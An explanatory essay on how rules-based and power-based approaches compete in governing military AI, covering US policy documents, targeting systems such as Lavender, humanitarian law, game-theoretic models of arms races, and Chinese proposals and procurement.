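# Rules-based and power-based norms in military AI, and what decides which prevails

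## The two approaches and the terms of the dispute

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces and the intelligence agencies that work with them. Much of it is routine, such as software that forecasts when an engine will need repair or plans how supplies reach a base. In uses closer to killing, programs sort drone footage and intercepted calls, pick out vehicles and people, propose them as targets, and in some weapons carry out the last part of the attack. Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States have all used such systems in recent wars.

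Governments, AI companies and investors disagree about how far to limit military uses of AI and who should set the limits. Their positions range between two approaches. Under a rules-based approach, armed forces use AI only within limits set in advance, people oversee it, and someone is accountable for breaches. Under a power-based approach, whoever commands the system decides how to use it, based on competitive advantage and their own discretion, and others can enforce few limits.

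In practice, governments and companies mix the two approaches. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and that in 2025 President Trump replaced a wider order on AI safety with one that seeks "global AI dominance". Google, Meta and OpenAI also changed position, at first banning military use of their models and later dropping the bans.

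### How strict, and who decides

Arguments about military AI tend to combine two questions: how strict the limits are, and who has the authority to set and enforce them.

Suppose an officer in a command post uses a program that reads surveillance data and proposes targets, which the officer approves or rejects. The general could require two independent sources before anyone strikes a person the program has proposed. That limit is strict, but the general can cancel it at any time, and nobody outside the army can insist on it. If fifty states signed a treaty promising to use such programs "responsibly", other governments would gain a say, but the officer's work would not change.

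Keeping the questions apart matters most for understanding the American position. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI across the US military and intelligence agencies. In it he orders faster adoption and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", but he also directs that AI systems operate in accordance with the law and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for respecting privacy and civil liberties. He grounds public trust in the military in an "unbroken chain of command and accountability", and the definition of that chain includes the word "lawful". It would therefore be a mistake to classify the memorandum as raw power.

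The US government accepts limits on military AI, mainly those already in law and in its own policy, but it concedes much less on authority. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block or disable a system the forces depend on, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. A power-based approach therefore still has legal limits, but the people who command the system also decide, for most purposes, what those limits require of it. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from a US privacy organisation, dismisses the government's assurances about rights as "lip service".

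Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took a different position in its dispute with the Pentagon. It wanted limits that were stricter than the law's and written by a private company. A person can support those limits and still object to a private company writing them.

### Proposing a target and choosing one

The officer's program is a decision-support system, which analyses data or proposes targets and actions while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone activates it.

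Two Israeli programs, Lavender and Gospel, are examples of decision support. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Lavender, which scores people by their phone and messaging patterns, social media links and changes of address, and flags the highest scorers for possible attack. Gospel does similar work for buildings, tunnels and bridges. Israel maintains that a human operator must always approve a strike. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

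It is not always clear which weapons count as autonomous. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* limits the term to weapons that find and pursue a target by themselves, which excludes "fire-and-forget" bombs, ordinary drones, and munitions that circle before hitting a target a person has picked. Yet *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that some critics of the US definition think it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. A weapon can also become autonomous in flight. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones, for example, sells a module that completes an attack after jamming cuts the pilot's link. Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that labels such as "human-in-the-loop" fail to describe how systems behave, and they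 want regulators to look at the behaviour instead.

The distinction is worth keeping because the two kinds of system tend to go wrong differently. With weapons that have only limited autonomy, Wood and colleagues worry mostly about reliability, meaning whether the weapon hits what it should. With programs that nominate targets, they worry that people hand over the moral work of deciding who might die while still signing the approval. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this worse. So does the way a screen presents its recommendations, since an officer who sees a name ranked first out of several hundred is already being steered toward an answer.

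### The law that already applies

A norm is a shared expectation about how an actor should behave, whether or not it is written into law. Armies follow some norms that are not in any treaty, and wartime habit can create new ones.

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, binds officers whatever software they use. The duty of distinction forbids attacks on civilians. The duty of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Rosen (2024) argues in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust* that AI does not change these duties, but that it is hard to interpret them for particular systems and to catch anyone who breaks them.

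States that joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also have a duty under Article 36 to determine, before using a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether it would break international law. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own orders. In the running example, a lawyer would certainly review the missile. It is much less clear whether one would review the program that chose where to send it because, as Rosen points out, decision-support systems do not necessarily fall under the rule. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would address a similar gap in US policy by treating the software "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a separate weapon system.

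Many governments and campaigners also want to require meaningful human control, which means control by people who have the information, time and authority to change what a system does. Nobody has agreed on exactly what this involves. The US Department of Defense instead requires weapon designers to make possible "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that also has no agreed definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that US diplomats called the phrase deliberately vague in 2016 because the right level changes with the setting.

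That is a reasonable ground, but it doesn't specify the conditions under which the officer decides. Suppose the program shows a score, hides the evidence, and puts up the next proposal a few seconds later. The officer formally makes the decision and has the authority to do so, but lacks the information and time. Critics raised this concern at a Washington hearing in September 2026, warning that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

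Accountability means that an identifiable person must answer for the outcome and can face consequences. Tan shows how it can be lost in a case with no obvious wrongdoer. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, so it hunts for them one by one and attacks in a way that breaks the law. Tan thinks current US definitions leave it unclear whether the commander who approved the formation as a target also approved that attack.

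### Where a limit can sit

Someone who wants to restrict the officer's program can do so in at least five places. The limits below are invented, but governments or developers could adopt similar ones.

| Place | A possible limit on the program | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer trains it to refuse to name individual people as targets | The developer, or anyone able to retrain it |
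| The contract | The developer's usage policy forbids targeting without human review | The company and the government, by renegotiating |
| Military orders | A second officer must check each proposal | Whoever gave the order, or a superior |
| National law | The army must record each approval and the evidence behind it | The legislature |
| A treaty | States agree never to attack a person on a program's proposal alone | The parties together, or one state for itself by withdrawing |

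Limits lower in the table generally take longer to make and to undo. They also operate further from the point where someone uses the system. A model's refusal stops the proposal immediately, but a treaty can't stop it until a government turns the treaty into orders and trains people to follow them.

The places where rules are set also affect one another. An any-lawful-use clause is a contract term that lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, whatever the developer's usage policy says. Once a government has this clause, the contract no longer adds limits beyond the law, so limits on use depend mainly on orders, statutes and treaties.

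The United States relies heavily on orders to govern military AI, and they are easy to change. The main one on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's 2012 Directive 3000.09. In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about any rewrite that would speed up fielding, shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment over force. Presidential orders are just as easy to change. NSPM-11 replaced a Biden administration memorandum and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, revoked some of that administration's restrictions.

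### The case for each approach

The argument for firm limits starts with the risk to civilians. AI models can fail abruptly in conditions unlike their training data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A tired officer makes a mistake once, but a program used in every command post can repeat it in all of them. Rosen warns that misidentification on a large enough scale could lead to strikes that kill civilians out of proportion to any military gain.

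Military AI could also escalate a conflict. An armed system patrolling a tense border might mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire, or advise soldiers to, before diplomats can intervene. People also have little reason to be careful if nobody will be able to tell who was responsible.

Armies also have selfish reasons to want limits on military AI. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre recalls that the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. People were in the loop both times, but the automation left them with a poor understanding of what the system was doing. After the second incident, the military in effect took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. Scharre also compares two pieces of malware. Stuxnet, aimed at Iranian centrifuges, reached computers in 150 countries,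 but its designers had built in safeguards and it did no collateral damage. Russia's NotPetya had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage worldwide.

These cases are good evidence for strictness but very little evidence about authority, because an army can learn from Patriot, or copy Stuxnet's safeguards, without giving anyone else a say in its rules.

The argument for leaving matters to commanders begins with deterrence. If AI gives an adversary a decisive advantage, a country that restricted its own use of AI may invite the attack it hoped to avoid. Rosen reports Kenneth Payne's version of this argument, which is that in some situations the most responsible course may be to regulate no further than existing law requires. Speed is a related worry. Scharre expects drone swarms to overwhelm human defenders, who will then need autonomous systems of their own. Jamming already disrupts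 remotely piloted weapons in Ukraine, and a former Pentagon official writing in War on the Rocks takes this as evidence that AI-enabled weapons are necessary.

Concern for civilians can also be an argument against restricting military AI. The Belfer Center describes systems that watch for passing civilians or for the symbols on humanitarian sites, and pause an attack when they find them. If those systems work, more civilians will die under a rule that delays them. Settling the question would require comparing the systems' errors with those of officers working without them in the same conditions, because design aims alone don't show how well the systems perform.

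The argument most particular to AI concerns democratic control. Voters choose the government that directs the armed forces, but not the company that supplies the software. The Belfer Center observes that national security now depends partly on the ethical standards and business decisions of a few technology firms. This is a strong reason not to let a company's terms of service determine how a country fights. But it is no reason to resist a statute, since legislatures are also elected, and little reason to resist a treaty that an elected government chooses to sign.

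### What it takes to prevail

Judging which approach is winning takes three tests: what governments and companies have written, what they practise, and what a breach costs.

The rules-based approach has wide support on paper. The United States, Britain and India have published similar principles for military AI, China has put more general ones to the United Nations, and by August 2024 more than 50 countries had endorsed a non-binding declaration on responsible military use. But the Belfer Center expects states to apply the shared vocabulary quite differently. People also assume that texts contain rules they do not. According to the former official in War on the Rocks, many people inside the Pentagon wrongly believed that Directive 3000.09 prohibited autonomous weapons. As Lawfare explains, the directive determines which systems need an extra round of senior review, and neither bans nor permits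 any specific type.

Practice can also differ from written policy. In 2019, seven years after the directive introduced that review, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was because no proposed weapon had met the criteria or because officials had waived the requirement, which the directive lets the deputy defence secretary do for most of the review in cases of "urgent military need".

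The hardest test for a norm to pass is whether breaking it carries a penalty. NSPM-11 requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though waivers of up to a year are available. This is a real penalty for suppliers, and officers who break the law of war still face military justice. But the memorandum includes the usual disclaimer that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so neither a supplier nor a bombed family can sue to enforce its promises. Even heavy penalties depend on someone noticing the breach, and Rosen thinks outsiders can hardly ever verify that an army used AI in a strike, because the same weapon can operate with or without AI and look the same.

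## Why competition pushes states toward fewer limits

A government can think an unrestricted weapon is dangerous and deploy it anyway, because it fears being the only one to hold back. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, a term that dates from around 1950.

### The security dilemma

The best-known account is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), in which the American political scientist Robert Jervis describes how many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that size could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. When Germany built a strong fleet of its own, the British saw it as a threat. No authority above the two governments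 could hold either to a promise to stop building warships.

Competition can push states toward fewer limits even when neither side wants a war. In Jervis's view, the security dilemma is driven most by the fear of being exploited, of holding back when a rival doesn't. A country that might not survive such a surprise has to act on the first ambiguous sign, while one that could survive it can wait and see.

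Poor imagination makes competition worse. A government that knows its own arms are defensive tends to assume that everyone else knows it too, so it takes any response as proof of hostility. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about extending a railway toward the Persian-Afghan border. The memo considers what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and recommends building without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

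The security dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defence, and when states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Software makes that distinction hard. A program that identifies incoming drones over a base could also help pick targets for an attack, and a rival can't see from outside which it is doing. Whether AI favours attack or defence is an open question, but leaders will act on what they believe. In 1914 most leaders believed that attack had the advantage, which gave both sides a reason to strike first, even though trenches and machine guns in fact favoured defence.

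These arguments do not justify restraint in every case. Jervis also warns that leaders who take the security dilemma seriously may mistake an aggressor for a state acting out of fear, as Britain did with Hitler's Germany.

### A game between two states

A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates when fear of a rival should lead a state to drop its limits on military AI. Two states each choose between restraint and unrestricted deployment, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one state's payoff.

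| | Rival restrained | Rival unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrained | 0 | −*l* |
| This state unrestricted | *g* − *c* | −*c* |

Here *g* is the advantage a state gains by deploying alone, *l* is its loss from falling behind, and *c* is the harm from errors, escalation and lost legitimacy. If both deploy, their advantages cancel out and each is left with the harm.

A state is better off deploying against a restrained rival if *g* is greater than *c*, and against an unrestricted rival if *l* is greater than *c*. Each condition may or may not hold, which gives four cases.

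| | *l* above *c* | *l* below *c* |
|---|---|---|
| *g* above *c* | Prisoner's dilemma: each state deploys whatever the other does | Chicken: each wants to deploy alone, but would sooner back down than have both deploy |
| *g* below *c* | Assurance game: each prefers to do whatever the other does | Restraint is best whatever the other does |

If *g* = 3, *l* = 2 and *c* = 1, a state that deploys alone gets 2, a state that holds back alone gets −2, and if both deploy, each gets −1. Each state does better by deploying, whatever the other does, so both deploy and get −1 instead of the 0 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round a promise of restraint doesn't change either state's best choice.

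If *g* is cut to 0.5, deploying alone brings −0.5, so neither state wants to go first, but each will still deploy if it expects the other to. The outcome then depends on how much each state trusts its rival to hold back. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice only if a state puts the chance of that at two-thirds or more, so two peaceful governments that each put it at 60% will both deploy.

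Chicken rewards nerve. Each side tries to convince the other that it will never back down, and the danger is that both succeed.

Analysts disagree about which game governments are playing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test dilemmas for AI models, presents a negotiation over lethal autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the wider AI contest between states the same way, because a stronger rival is an immediate danger while AI that becomes misaligned with human aims is a later one. In the terms used here, governments count *g* and *l* in full but discount *c* because it arrives later.

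*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers a more hopeful answer. It models two states deciding whether to race toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. At first both states are forced to race, but as the potential harm from losing control rises, the outcome can come to depend on trust, and eventually both can pause out of self-interest. If one state is ahead, it may pause while the state behind gambles on catching up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, the state behind instead holds off until it draws level, provided that it is weak or the rivalry is moderate.

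Roussel and colleagues allow the potential loss to exceed anything a state could win, so it isn't very surprising that a large enough loss makes a pause rational. The loss they have in mind could be as large as human extinction. A program that proposes targets can do terrible harm, but hardly on that scale, so their optimism applies only partly to military AI. Two of them also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence for now.

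The game applies *c* only to the state that deploys, although an accidental escalation would hurt both. If a restrained state suffers half of the harm its rival causes, restraint protects it less, and it will respond to its rival's deployment by deploying too once *l* exceeds half of *c*.

### When the choice comes round again

Rivals usually face the same choice many times, which lets each punish the other for cheating. Suppose both hold back, but each will permanently switch to unrestricted deployment if it catches the other in a breach. Let *p* be the probability of detecting a breach in the round it happens. Let *d*, the discount factor, be the weight a government gives the next round relative to the present one.

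A cheat gains *g* − *c* at once. With probability *p* the rival notices, and in every later round both states get −*c* instead of 0. Discounted and added up, that future loss is *dc* / (1 − *d*). Restraint holds if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

*g* − *c* ≤ *dpc* / (1 − *d*)

The same condition deters a state that plans to keep cheating until it is caught, because it faces the same choice again after each undetected round.

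With *g* = 3, *l* = 2 and *c* = 1, the immediate gain is 2. At *d* = 0.9 the future loss is 9, so a detection rate of about 22% is enough to sustain restraint. At *d* = 0.7 the loss is only 2.33, and the required rate rises to about 86%. If *d* is below two-thirds, even certain detection is not enough. Leaders who see a 30% chance each round that war will end the arrangement should use a *d* no higher than 0.7, even if they are not short-sighted. Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain when the two sides most expect to fight.

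Raising the cost of deployment, *c*, from 1 to 1.5 helps a great deal, because it cuts the detection rates by half, to about 11% and 43%.

Several assumptions in the game make restraint easier to sustain. Permanent retaliation is a harsh threat, and if retaliation lasts only five rounds, the required value of *p* at *d* = 0.9 rises from 22% to 54%. Rosen doubts that outsiders can ever verify the use of AI in a strike, so even 22% looks hard to achieve. The game also excludes false alarms, although a single mistaken accusation would end restraint for ever under permanent retaliation. Finally, it assumes that both states have the same value of *c* and know it, whereas a real government that is confident in its engineers will think its own errors unlikely and use a smaller value.

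Jervis suggests breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that cheating once gains little and does the victim little harm. This works better for limits on, say, the number of drones at a border than for limits on a capability that a single software update can add.

A race can continue because rivals are slow to learn when one of them stops. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms whose technology becomes more profitable and more likely to cause a shared disaster as they develop it, and notes that the model may also fit states. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. If the news travels slowly enough, both firms can keep racing indefinitely, because whichever stops first falls behind before the other finds out and follows. But faster detection can also backfire at moderate levels of trust, because each firm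 is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. The danger in this model comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so the model fits AI laboratories better than armies in the field.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In each round, paired participants chose between safe development and unsafe development, which moved them ahead 1.5 times as fast and paid more. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would take more care at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Among the 338 participants analysed, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had done so the round before and,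 less consistently, if they had fallen behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their registered predictions had failed, and the participants were not national leaders. Still, these patterns are roughly what one would expect from the security dilemma.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitors who choose how much danger to accept, whereas the mo discussion so far has treated the danger of deployment as fixed. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

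A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of µ / (*en*), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. The number of teams matters because a given reduction in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the added risk counts only if that team wins. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it gives less weight to the harm its victory might cause.

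When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. When every team's capability is public, the leader can be careful if it is far ahead of the second-place team, but it takes more risks if the gap is small.

With maximum enmity and µ = 2, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
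| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race generally becomes more dangerous with more competitors and with more knowledge of capabilities, but both results have exceptions. When capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own strength, extra teams reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that gamble. When enmity and the relative importance of capability (µ) are both low, the race can be safer if teams know each other's strength than if they know only their own, though it is never more dangerous when they know neither.

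Later models support parts of this. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more developers shifts those resources toward speed. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model races for dangerous military technology and find that information about rivals can increase competition or reduce it, as when states discover they are far apart in the race.

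In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are, whereas the repeated game depends on learning whether a rival has broken a limit. The paper is therefore not an argument against inspections. A real inspection would probably reveal some of both. Inspectors who can confirm that a human approved each strike, without learning how good the targeting software is, would therefore help more than inspectors who see everything.

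The model's largest assumption is that there is one prize and the first team takes it. Military AI mostly doesn't work that way. For example, an army that adopts a better targeting program in March may lose its edge by September.

### Is it an arms race?

In 2015, prominent AI and robotics researchers warned that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Scharre (2021) replies in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that military competition in AI doesn't meet the usual definition of an arms race. The political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race in 1979 as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more rivals at once, driven by their rivalry. Military spending ordinarily grew 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race its growth exceeded 10% and could reach 25%.

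AI fell far short of that. Bloomberg Government estimated US military AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of a defence budget of over $700 billion. In a later interview that Rodriguez summarises, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and spoke of an "adoption competition" between military cultures. Shares this small can't push a whole defence budget into abnormal growth, but they don't show how quickly the AI portion is growing. A budget is also a poor measure of a technology that armies can often add to weapons they already own.

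Pressure for speed can operate without a spending race, so the definition matters less than it seems. Scharre makes the same point and quotes Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, who asked in 2016 how a country that keeps people involved should respond if competitors hand decisions to machines that are faster, even if the machines decide badly. Each side automates a little more to keep up, neither gains a lasting lead, and both end up with forces that can act faster than their leaders can think. High-frequency trading created a similar problem in financial markets, where prices can collapse within moments. Regulators imposed "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too quickly. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on such limits themselves.

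Haste can also make a system unsafe before it reaches the battlefield. During development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, schedule pressure led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused an Osprey to crash in April 2000, killing 19 service members. Scharre's example shows how militaries cut corners, but the pressure came from a funding deadline, so it is weak evidence that foreign rivalry has the same effect.

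Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further and argue that talk of a race helps create one. When one government announces that it must win, the other sees its investment as aggressive and responds, which then seems to prove that the race was real. They also doubt that winning would bring much, because AI competition has no finish line and rivals soon catch up. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later.

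If leaks make leads last only a quarter as long, *g* and *l* fall from the illustrative 3 and 2 to 0.75 and 0.5. Both are then below the cost of 1, so restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does.

Two things count against this conclusion. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads, such as the one in stealth aircraft, have lasted for decades. Four months is also a long time in a war. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory, and a government that expects a short, decisive war over Taiwan will still worry about a rival's lead even if it would fade within months.

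### What war does to the usual brakes

Civilian technology meets resistance as it spreads. A hospital that adopts an unproven diagnostic tool risks a lawsuit, and a judge notices when a chatbot invents a precedent. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Sullivan (2026), a law professor at the US military academy at West Point, argues that war weakens this resistance, partly because of the incentives it creates. Even a marginal advantage can be worth having in war, and commanders plan for the worst an enemy might do. Under the Pentagon's AI strategy, the department is to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", and exercises that fail to make meaningful use of AI could lose funding.

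Other people also bear the consequences of many of the mistakes. Taxpayers cover failed projects. Under the "Test in Ukraine" programme, foreign firms try out weapons in a live war and get quick feedback, while Ukrainian soldiers and civilians face the risk of failures. Sullivan points out that armies judge proportionality strike by strike, so a program that finds many more lawful targets can greatly increase total civilian deaths without any single attack breaking the rule.

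Secrecy then keeps outsiders from finding out. Even insiders struggle to find out, because they may never learn who was in a building and their institutions reward reports of success. Military researchers attributed about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification.

In the game, governments therefore act on a smaller *c* than the true one. Suppose the true cost of deployment is 4. With *g* = 3 and *l* = 2, restraint would be best whatever the rival did. But if three-quarters of the cost falls on civilians, allies and foreign soldiers, the government acts as though *c* were 1, which puts it back in the prisoner's dilemma. Courts, journalists and legislatures can therefore change states' incentives without a treaty, by making a government bear costs it would otherwise pass on.

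Sullivan describes military AI as being in "a full sprint", but militaries usually buy equipment slowly. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from conception to its first operational deployment. Scharre points out that slow militaries can still be hasty. The F-35 went into production before its first test flight, a decision an official later called "acquisition malpractice".

### Limits that make an army stronger

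Competition also gives states a reason for caution, since an army that fields unreliable AI may hurt itself. In *AI Is Already at War*, Flournoy (2023), a former senior Pentagon official who has advised companies selling military AI, argues that the United States must speed up adoption or risk losing its military superiority to China. But Flournoy also warns that an enemy could trick a vision system into attacking a civilian vehicle, or feed it data that shuts it down, and that a faulty system could kill American troops. After the first bad failure, soldiers would stop trusting the technology and politicians might suspend or ban it. The US Army's experience with Patriot in 2003 is a fair example of what Flournoy fears.

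For a system like that, *c* is higher than both *g* and *l*, and a sensible general holds it back whatever the enemy does. Testing, a working off switch and operators who understand the system all make an army more effective. So does control over escalation, because no government wants its own drones to start a war by accident. A state can adopt these limits alone, without trusting anyone, so they are the easiest part of a rules-based approach to achieve.

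Self-interest is less reliable than this suggests, though. Armed forces tolerate accidents that would ruin an airline. Over 5,000 US service members died in accidents outside combat between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. The Pentagon also wanted dependable weapons, but in 2019 it still lacked good methods for testing AI. That year the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that Congress had asked to study the matter, found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications performed well and safely.

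Reliability also justifies only some limits. It gives an army no reason to admit foreign inspectors, or to let a court or a supplier overrule a commander. It doesn't protect civilians from a system that works, because a program that identifies people accurately is as useful to a commander who accepts ten civilian deaths per strike as to one who accepts none.

Limits that states accept because the technology is unreliable also weaken as it improves. Better software makes fewer mistakes, so *c* falls, and once it drops below both *g* and *l*, a state that used to hold back out of self-interest faces a prisoner's dilemma. Soldiers and humanitarian lawyers both want engineers to fix a targeting program's errors, but doing so also removes the army's own best reason for keeping the program switched off.

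## What China and Russia say and do

People who want fewer limits on military AI often argue that China and Russia accept none, so any country that restricts itself will fall behind. This argument depends mostly on how much Chinese and Russian commanders let machines decide, and there is very little evidence on that. It depends less on the two governments' promises, which are public, and on the weapons their forces have built, which both countries like to show off.

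### The weapons China would ban

China officially supports a ban. In December 2016 it told the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, that it favoured a binding protocol like the one on blinding lasers. In April 2018 its delegation called for a ban. But Lawfare pointed out that China's position paper, released a few days earlier, left out the protocol and described the weapons very narrowly. *China's Position on Autonomous Weapons* instead says China still endorsed a treaty that year, and lists the five features in China's definition of the weapons. The last column below is an inference from those features.

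| Feature | Meaning | What would take a weapon outside the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough payload to kill | A payload that only disables equipment |
| Autonomy | No person intervenes or has control at any point in the task | A person who approves one step |
| No termination | Nobody can stop it after activation | A working off switch |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims whatever the conditions or targets | Software that attacks only certain targets |
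| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities | Software that engineers freeze before launch |

In a 2022 working paper archived by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2022), China proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It defined the unacceptable kind by much the same features. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, explains that the prohibition applies only to weapons with all five features.

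China could sign its own proposed ban and give up almost nothing, because the ban covers only weapons that are both indiscriminate and impossible to switch off. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, since existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks and a weapon that nobody can switch off endangers its owner. A swarm that chose and attacked vehicles by itself for hours would fall outside the ban if its operator could recall it.

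The rules for "acceptable" weapons might matter more. China wants them to guarantee "appropriate" human involvement, which is about as vague as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", so both governments accept a limit that they can interpret for themselves.

At a 2021 CCW conference, China's envoy, Li Song, opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. This principle suits China's interests because the country is trying to catch up with the United States.

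### What the Chinese military is buying

Chinese military writers expect "informatized" warfare, which relies on networks and precision weapons, to give way to "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is used throughout reconnaissance, planning, command and weapons. China's leaders also expect AI to be central to future wars, according to *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University. But such doctrine describes an ambition and doesn't settle which decisions people would still make.

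Procurement records are more concrete evidence. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) is based on thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024 for command, surveillance and targeting technology, among other things. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarises a related article by the same researchers, lists projects on unmanned combat vehicles, drone swarms, deepfakes, ship tracking, and finding targets on land, at sea and in space.

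The buying continued in 2025. BusinessWorld reported that Reuters had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The Emerging Technology Observatory describes another document, a request for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles.

A tender is good evidence that a unit wanted something, but it doesn't prove that a supplier delivered it, that it worked, or that the unit planned to remove people from decisions. The sample could also understate what the PLA is buying, since the PLA presumably keeps its most sensitive purchases out of public notices.

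Some of the people who publicise these records are advocating a policy. The Observatory uses them to argue for restricting China's access to American computing power, and its argument is stronger if the PLA looks ambitious. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters also drew on tenders collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, but could not verify all of them. DeepSeek and the Chinese defence ministry did not reply to Reuters' questions.

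### What the exercises show

China advertises its unmanned forces. In August 2026 the military's news site, China Military Online, published footage of soldiers training with robot dogs and drones (*Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training*, 2026) and of army drones finding and striking an unmanned vessel (*When Drones Swoop*, 2026). In March, state television had shown a demonstration of Atlas, a drone swarm system with a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle.

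Such footage shows that the equipment exists and can work in a staged setting. It can't show whether a person or software chose the target, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one look the same on film. The Atlas command vehicle suggests that people supervise the swarm, but it doesn't show whether they approve each attack.

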